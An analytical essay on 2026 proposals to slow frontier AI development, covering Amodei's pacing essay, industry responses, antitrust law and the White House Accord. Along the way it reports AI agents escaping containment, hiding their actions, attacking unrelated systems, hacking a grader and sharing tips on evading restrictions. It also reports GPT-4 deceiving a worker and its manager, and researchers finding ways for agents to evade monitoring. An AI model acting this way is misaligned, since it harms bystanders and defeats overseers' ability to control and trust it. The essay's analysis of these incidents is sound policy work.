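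As marketing, the essay contained both good and bad news for investors. A model that can nearly build its successor is very valuable, and Tom Brown used the same trend to attract investors in November. But a company is worth less if it expects to stop using such a model when its rivals stop. Investors could disregard that drawback if they thought, as Giansiracusa did, that the rivals would never agree.

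Both motives may be at work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Even if people at Anthropic sincerely believe what they say about the risks, they could still find reasons not to slow down when the time comes.

The timing cannot separate the explanations, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both have wanted to publish in June. Better evidence would be something that a cynical company would avoid:

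- Anthropic could repeat the offer in its prospectus, where misleading statements can lead to lawsuits, and tell investors what a pause would do to its revenue.
- It could spend a stated share of its budget on verification, and let inspectors try out their methods in its own data centers before any rival agreed to the same.
- It could name the companies and the test results that would make it slow down, which would leave it fewer excuses.
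- It could support a rule that hurt its own business more than its competitors'.

Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere company would be four times as likely as a cynical one to open its data centers to inspectors. If Anthropic did so, the reader should become 80% confident that it was sincere. The June essay should barely change the reader's initial 50% estimate.

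### Governments, rivals and the July statement

Favaro and Clark promised that in the coming months Anthropic would bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies to discuss recursive self-improvement and ways to coordinate. "We'll publish what comes out of it," they wrote. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company also planned to raise the subject with lawmakers.

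No rival accepted the offer at the time. The closest thing to a response was *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by the companies' employees and published on 28 July. It asked the American government to support the technical and diplomatic tools that countries would need to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. They included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names.

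According to MINT Research, Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company and drew on the June essay to explain why. The signatories asked for less than Favaro and Clark had offered. They wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not say their employers would join one. Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the large number of signatures to this restraint and to the use of the word "pace" instead of "pause". Nate Soares called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". Dean Ball, who signed as an OpenAI employee, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which would be much easier to reach than an agreement among every country.

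OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month, which probably did more than Anthropic's essay to change minds at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defences. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of the AI companies that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". He was referring to the July statement, which was worded less boldly.

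Clark (2026) raised the subject again in *Import AI 468*, comparing the industry to a vehicle and welcoming a think tank's proposals to add more of the pedals and sensors it would need to slow down in a crisis.

By early December, six months after the offer, Anthropic appears to have published no results from the conversations it promised. It may have held the conversations privately, or rivals and governments may have declined to take part. Publishing even a list of who came and what they refused to accept would have helped others judge whether the condition in Anthropic's offer could ever be met.

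## September 2026: Amodei's argument for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, three months after Anthropic made its offer, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had said that slowing AI down substantially was untenable, mainly because of China. Now he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and he wanted the industry to begin immediately.

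Amodei wanted companies to keep training better models but take longer to make each one safe. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. Connor Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the preference for slowing down over stopping to a fatalism he sees across the industry. In this view, somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented, so an indefinite pause is impractical, and companies can only hope to slow development enough to get safeguards ready in time.

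### What changed his mind

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mostly because it was getting better at building its own successors. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In June he had asked only for outside tests of automated research. As evidence, he cited what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about themselves, which does not show how much faster their models were improving. METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at twice their earlier rate gives his claim some outside support.

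The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and hid what they were doing. Amodei wrote that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

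Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By comparison, NotPetya, one of the costliest cyberattacks on record, caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

This fear assumes that the agents' abilities will keep growing quickly while their misalignment stays about the same. The assumption about misalignment may be too pessimistic, since Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders will also have better AI. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

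Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He expected sceptics to reply that one company had failed to contain its agents and should build better containment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions.

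The two reasons are much stronger together, because if AI becomes much more capable every few months, containment that held the last model may not hold the next one. If models were improving slowly, companies could respond to the attack by fixing their containment and carrying on. Faster progress would mostly be good news if models were reliable.

### Three steps, and who has to take them

So far the plan binds only Anthropic, and only to the first step. The company promised to give embedded evaluators, from organizations such as METR, the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators will get desks, badges and company laptops. They may publish their findings, and Anthropic will have no editorial control. They will examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models.

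Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid that much by people invested in Anthropic would hardly be independent, while evaluators paid a fifth of it would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

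Karpf is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. But it would have to do so in public, and evaluators who can publish freely have some power even if they cannot impose fines. Amodei also wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies, so he was not relying on goodwill alone. Supervisors with legal powers do not always succeed either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors when it failed in 2023.

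In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Only this step would directly slow AI development, but the meaning of "unchecked" is unclear. If it means progress that no evaluator has approved, a company that did its safety work quickly could go as fast as it liked. If it means unrestrained progress, the companies would need to agree on a speed.

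In the third step, the governments of the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as possible, with attention to verification. Nolan reports that Amodei wanted to start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be valuable, but it would not slow AI development.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so companies in the democracies could agree to slow down before China agreed to anything. In June, Favaro and Clark had made Anthropic's slowdown conditional on other developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, also slowing down. Amodei's condition is easier to meet because nearly all the leading companies are American.

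The three steps don't require Anthropic to slow down while it waits for the others. The company first attached a delay to a particular model in November. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

### Why 2026 and not 2023?

Amodei still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. The question then, he wrote, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to address their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that if researchers used even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going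 seriously wrong.

Amodei is right about the kind of failure that worried him most. No model in 2023 could have organized a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody could have studied one then. But researchers learned more from the models of 2023 than his comparison suggests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, testers saw it pretend to have poor eyesight to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In November, Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio, where it traded on an inside tip and then lied to its manager about why.

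Some methods also carried over to stronger models. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers separated out many of the concepts inside a tiny language model, and by May 2024 they had applied the same method to a full-sized Claude. Amodei began his career in biology, where researchers similarly learned a great deal about how human genes work by studying bacteria.

Much of the other work did not depend on how strong the models were. The 2023 pause letter called for laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Amodei was still asking for common standards and outside evaluators in September 2026. In 2023, companies could have started training evaluators and Congress could have started drafting the law. Amodei also wrote that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate about how to use AI, which was equally true in 2023.

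Amodei's position is easiest to defend if companies and governments will agree to slow down only once. In that case, they should save the slowdown for when it will do the most good. That points to waiting for stronger models, because researchers would probably learn more from a year of studying strong models than weak ones.

But this argument doesn't establish when to stop waiting. Next year's models will nearly always teach researchers more than this year's, so in 2029 somebody could dismiss the models of 2026 as bacteria. The reason to stop waiting has to be the risk of leaving it too late. Suppose an extra year of safety research is worth *g* times as much if the industry saves it for next year's models, but with probability *p* next year will be too late. Waiting is better only if *g*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. If the value of the research doubles each year, *p* has to be below 50%,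 and if it grows by a quarter, *p* has to be below 20%.

Both of Amodei's reasons for changing his mind are reasons to think that *p* has risen, so he could consistently reject a pause in 2023 and want a slower pace in 2026. Still, the first threshold is alarming because, with research doubling in value, the argument would support waiting even at a 40% risk of missing the last chance. A company that could slow down a little in 2023 and again in 2026 would not have had to take that risk.

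### How slow, and for how long?

In outlining the three steps, Amodei doesn't say how fast capabilities may improve, when companies should agree by, or at what level of capability they should slow down further. It's reasonable to leave some of this to negotiation. But without a specified rate, two companies could both say they were pacing the frontier while one improved its models three times as fast as the other.

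Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate of how much companies would have to slow down. If the critical level is the one at which a swarm could take over the internet, it is 6 to 12 months away at the current speed. To gain a year, companies would have to take 18 to 24 months to reach it, and to gain two years, 30 to 36 months. That means slowing to between a fifth and a half of their current speed. If AI has been improving at twice its earlier rate, half speed would be a return to that earlier rate, which fits his remark that progress would still seem fast, but a fifth of the current speed would be a much larger sacrifice.

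Amodei also wrote that the United States would not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. That is hard to reconcile with gaining a year or two unless China slows down as well. If Chinese companies keep their current pace, the time American companies gain before China catches up equals the lead they started with, however much they slow down. Suppose they have a six-month lead and go to half speed. China draws level after 12 months, by which time American models have advanced as far as they would otherwise have done in six, so the Americans have gained six months. If they went to a fifth of their speed instead, China would draw level after seven and a half months, and they would again have gained six.

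Recent estimates put the best Chinese models about three to seven months behind the best public American ones. American companies could gain more time if chip controls lengthened their lead, as Amodei hopes, or if Chinese companies slowed down because they had less to learn from American models. Otherwise, gaining a year or two would require an agreement with China, which he expects to be the hardest step to verify.

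Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short. In his reply to Amodei's second essay on pacing, he wrote that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", because nobody will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI helping the research. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei expects a slower pace among American companies to reduce the risk greatly, but if Lifland is right, it would reduce the risk only somewhat.

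### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any AI company may slow down by itself, but if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers lose improvements that competition would have brought, much as they lose when rivals agree to produce less.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. An AI company that told a court it had to stop racing its rivals because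 the race might kill people would be making a similar argument, though with much more at stake.

Governments have also acted against agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A judge might sympathize more with Amodei, because he wants to hold back a dangerous technology and the carmakers were holding back a safer one. The judge would still have to consider how the agreement affected competition.

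Amodei recognized the problem. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the American government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A narrow waiver would not be enough for his second step, because it would let companies tell one another about dangerous behaviour in their models but would not necessarily let them agree on how fast to improve those models.

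Six days after the essay came out, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance.

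The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the plaintiffs cite this statement as evidence of intent. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

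The plaintiffs complain that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they accept that each company is free to slow down by itself and that all of them are free to ask for regulation. But if AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each has a reason to keep racing however responsible its leaders are, and only collective restraint or a law would change that.

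The plaintiffs' case has weaknesses. They must prove that the companies made an agreement, and merely imitating each other does not count as one. The vagueness of Amodei's plan helps the defendants, because none of them publicly accepted a rate and a promise to admit evaluators does not limit anybody's speed. The subscribers must also show a loss, which is difficult so soon after the essay. A precise agreement would do more for safety but would also be easier to attack in court.

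The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. This is a rough guide to American law, since no court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Almost none | Nothing needed |
| Each company separately admits evaluators | Low | Keeping one company's plans from reaching another |
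| Rivals discuss dangerous behaviour in their models | Moderate, if they also reveal product plans | A narrow waiver |
| Rivals agree on safety tests for new models | Moderate, since a court may weigh benefits against harm | A law that exempts or requires the tests |
| Rivals agree on a maximum rate of improvement | High | A law that exempts or requires the limit |

The second row could cause legal trouble if the same organization worked inside several companies, because rivals can break the law by coordinating through a shared partner. Evaluators would have to be careful about assuring one company that another was slowing down, even though that assurance is what a company in a stag hunt most needs.

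How much government approval would protect companies depends on its form. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but that would not stop private plaintiffs like these. Congress can protect companies from both, and did so in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence in court if they follow a government-approved voluntary agreement, as makers and distributors of medical supplies did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

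The legally safest course would be a law requiring every frontier company to slow down, because the companies would not need a private agreement that could be challenged. American law generally protects rivals who lobby together for such a law, so the companies could ask for one now.

An American exemption would not cover the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

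An antitrust exemption had little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. By "moat-digging," the administration meant that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, though they too thought safety talks could proceed under a suitable structure.

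These critics have a point, because companies allowed to agree on a pace could choose one that suits them and use the meetings to hinder new competitors. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the talks. His request would be easier to accept if officials attended, the companies published what they agreed, and a regulator rather than the companies set any limit on the pace.

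## September 2026: how other leaders and governments responded

Amodei published his essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it. Of the three, only Altman promised to do anything. He said he would let in outside evaluators, but he did not promise to build models more slowly.

That Tuesday, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon had explained on X why he was leaving Anthropic and AI altogether. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His resignation is good evidence that he believed this, but it doesn't show that he was right.

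*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to act, 51 days before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. That would explain why they all spoke on the same day, but the attack on Hugging Face could also have frightened them all.

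### What the endorsers agreed to

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps its commitment to provide this access.

He later wrote that with pacing, AI progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing would be "well worth this cost". By this explanation, the slower pace results from doing the safety work properly, so OpenAI would not need to agree on a speed with anyone. But if AI made the safety work faster, OpenAI could speed up again and still say it was pacing itself.

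Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision may be a costly signal, but it did not leave OpenAI short of money. By the end of the month, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through", but he did not commit Google to anything. By then he was chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have had to agree to any promise on Google's behalf. Hassabis's July plan, which included 30-day reviews and a standards body, was much more specific than his endorsement.

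Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but did not say that Microsoft would admit any. He objected to leaving the effort to "a handful of entities" and wanted other countries, other fields and universities to take part. Including them would make an agreement fairer but slower to reach. The companies he had in mind are also the ones that would have to slow down.

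Late that night David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season "psyop". The dare is a fair test of whether the companies would accept any disadvantage on their own, but not of their sincerity, since a company can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Both companies later accepted some disadvantage. OpenAI paused some of its training eight days after the dare, following trouble with one of its own models, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November.

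### "Dario is right"

Musk's endorsement was three words long. He added later that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", which is true. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. (Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks that letter.)

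Musk's actions in 2023 are harder to reconcile with his alarm. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date of the letter calling for a six-month pause, and announced the company in July, before the six months were over. He didn't break the letter's terms, because it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker. But a newcomer gains a lot if the leading companies stop for six months. Either worry about AI or a desire for time to catch up would have led him to sign, so his signature is poor evidence of his motive.

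xAI kept expanding after it had caught up. In 2024 it built a data center in Memphis called Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in about four months, and then doubled it. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary was for xAI's Grok 4. When Epoch AI compared Huawei's big data center with the world's largest in November 2026, the world's largest was Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX, which Musk has since merged with xAI. On 15 September, three days after "Dario is right", Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

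Musk also earns money from a rival's growth, because he rents computing capacity to Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. Amodei's kind of slowdown need not reduce those earnings much, because a company that takes longer over each model still needs chips for safety research and for serving customers. A cap on compute would hurt Musk both as an AI developer and as a seller of computing capacity. He is also one of the few people who could slow Anthropic down without a treaty or a law, by declining to rent it more capacity, but that would cost him money and Anthropic could look for it elsewhere.

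He made his most concrete proposal before the essay, in an interview with the Economist that summer. Competitors would get "a week or two" to review each new model before its release. He thought officials would struggle to judge whether a model was safe, while competitors understand the technology and "have an incentive to keep the others honest". But competitors also have an incentive to exaggerate a fault that would delay a rival's product, so somebody neutral would have to settle disputes. A review before release would also not stop a company from using the model in its own research.

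### The case against slowing down together

Mark Zuckerberg answered Amodei on 15 September. His main argument was that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so companies already have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that Meta had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without first asking anyone else to do the same.

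The argument works for faults that customers notice, but it works badly for the attack that started the debate, because Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and the agents were being tested before anyone could buy them. Zuckerberg also pointed out that companies face "significant liability" for harm, which does protect bystanders like Hugging Face. But liability deters a company only from damage it could be made to pay for. It is a weak deterrent against the losses of hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei feared, and it does not deter the extinction that Coxon feared.

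Meta's own record does little to support Zuckerberg's rejection of a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had disclosed a test in which one of its models reached beyond the test environment. But Zuckerberg said that a significant majority of Meta's computing power would go to serving people rather than to racing towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI used only about half of its capacity to serve users in 2025. If Zuckerberg keeps to that division, Meta may be putting a smaller share of its computing power into the race than OpenAI, whose leader endorsed a slowdown.

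Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the same side at a Salesforce conference that day. He said that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws and called the choice between speed and safety false. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so he has more to lose from a slowdown than almost anybody. His rule assumes that a company knows when its model is unsafe, but OpenAI did not know its agents were unsafe until they had escaped.

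At the same event a few hours earlier, Amodei had given a different reason not to fear a slower pace. He said companies were getting "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If that guess is right, customers could get 10 to 20 times as much value from existing models. A slowdown would then hurt the economy far less than it would hurt a company whose investors are counting on the next model.

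The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source, which would leave "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Amodei had not called for a ban on open models, but a safety standard would shut them out of the frontier if it required developers to be able to monitor or withdraw copies of their models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anybody can run a copy, and the developer can do neither. Meta and Nvidia have both released open models, so such a standard would affect them too.

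Whether Palihapitiya is right depends on who would have to slow down. The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones. If only the closed companies slowed, open developers would catch up and Anthropic's power would shrink. If open developers also had to slow, the current ranking would stay the same, with Anthropic near the top. Amodei wanted an agreement among "frontier companies", which leaves out open developers until they catch up, when someone would have to decide whether to include them.

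President Trump told reporters at his golf course in Ireland on the Sunday that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He allowed that "we could put guardrails", but he was mainly concerned about China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Parrack (2026) responds to that concern in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought. He takes pacing to mean running AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for it, while companies keep selling AI as before. He argues that the United States can do this without losing its lead because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not the few months by which its research leads. If China's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power have been growing, China would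 need about 2.4 years to reach today's American level.

Even if Chinese models caught up during a slowdown, American companies could run about nine copies of their models for every copy that Chinese companies ran. That advantage matters a great deal if power comes from having many AI workers, but less if one stolen or escaped model can do enormous damage. It would also do little to reassure an American official who believed, like Trump, that there will be a single winner.

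### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump brought the companies together in Washington. On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all kinds of AI. Microsoft did not sign the accord.

Mascellino describes the four layers of control that they agreed companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

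- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

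The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Nothing in the pact limits how fast anyone may improve a model. Huang and Zuckerberg both signed it, which suggests as much, because two weeks earlier Huang had told companies to run as fast as they could and Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as finished.

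The same day's news showed little sign of restraint. At its developer conference, OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products meant to act more independently. Halfway through Altman's speech there, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Trump backed building more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

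The Accord could still slow development indirectly if companies waited for each audit to finish before starting their next model, but the signatories did not agree to wait. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 16 weeks and an audit takes two weeks. If the company starts the next model during the audit, it loses no time. If it waits, each model takes 18 weeks and the company moves at 89% of its old speed. To gain even one extra year before AI reaches the level Amodei feared, companies would have to move at half speed or less, so they would have to wait at least 16 weeks for each audit.

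### Deadlines, auditors and evaluators

Trump assigned the follow-up to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. One of its purposes was reportedly to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline in early 2027.

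The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law, so its chairman's part in the talks may make the companies less nervous about meeting, though his participation does not exempt them from private lawsuits.

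The six companies accepted dates when they met the task force on 3 December. The first two columns below follow *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | Could it slow a model down? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the team can hold a model back |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Only if the company waits for the findings |
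| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Yes, if a model fails them and they are strict |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Yes, if the committee orders a delay |

These pledges improve on the September text, which had no dates. But Stan notes that they are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Some of the wording is also weak. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, and the minimum standards are "internal", which lets each company decide what the minimum is.

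An auditor makes it more likely that a company neglecting its controls will be caught. But there is no fine, no power to block a release and no rule about pace to enforce, so a company that is caught faces only embarrassment. Embarrassment may matter to a company about to sell shares, provided that the auditor can publish its findings. In September, Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish, but the Accord's signatories did not promise their auditors the same.

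This kind of auditor also sees less than an embedded evaluator, who can notice things nobody asked about. By early December, the four leaders who welcomed Amodei's essay held quite different positions on this.

| Endorser | Promised embedded evaluators in September | Has an auditor to hire by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Musk, SpaceX | No | Yes |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes, through Google |
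| Nadella, Microsoft | No, but he liked the idea | No |

It is harder to establish whether permanent evaluators had started work by then at OpenAI, or at Anthropic, which had promised them first. OpenAI had given outsiders deep access, but only for a short time. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents and had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. Their findings show how inside access can be useful.

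Using embedded evaluators had not become general practice by 30 November, when Amodei was still asking for a law to require them. This requirement is one of five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Talks with China

Amodei's plan also needed China's cooperation, but the first reaction there was hostile. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after the essay, reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". The complaint was predictable because, on the day Amodei asked democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called on the American government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China".

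After a summit in September, the United States nonetheless announced a regular channel for discussing AI with China and another for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither phrase commits either country to a particular pace of AI development. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

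The incident channel is probably the most useful of these. If a swarm of American agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had sent it. A trusted way for American officials to explain that it was an accident and how to stop it could prevent a war. The channel could also build some of the trust that a slowdown would need, since each side would learn whether the other reports its accidents honestly. But building that trust takes time, and Amodei worried that a swarm could take over the internet by September 2027. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

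## August to November 2026: what OpenAI paused and what it continued

OpenAI had stopped some of its training before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and it stopped more on 20 September. Later that month it held back a model it had planned to release in October. It continued to release new generations of its flagship model, with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

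| When | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
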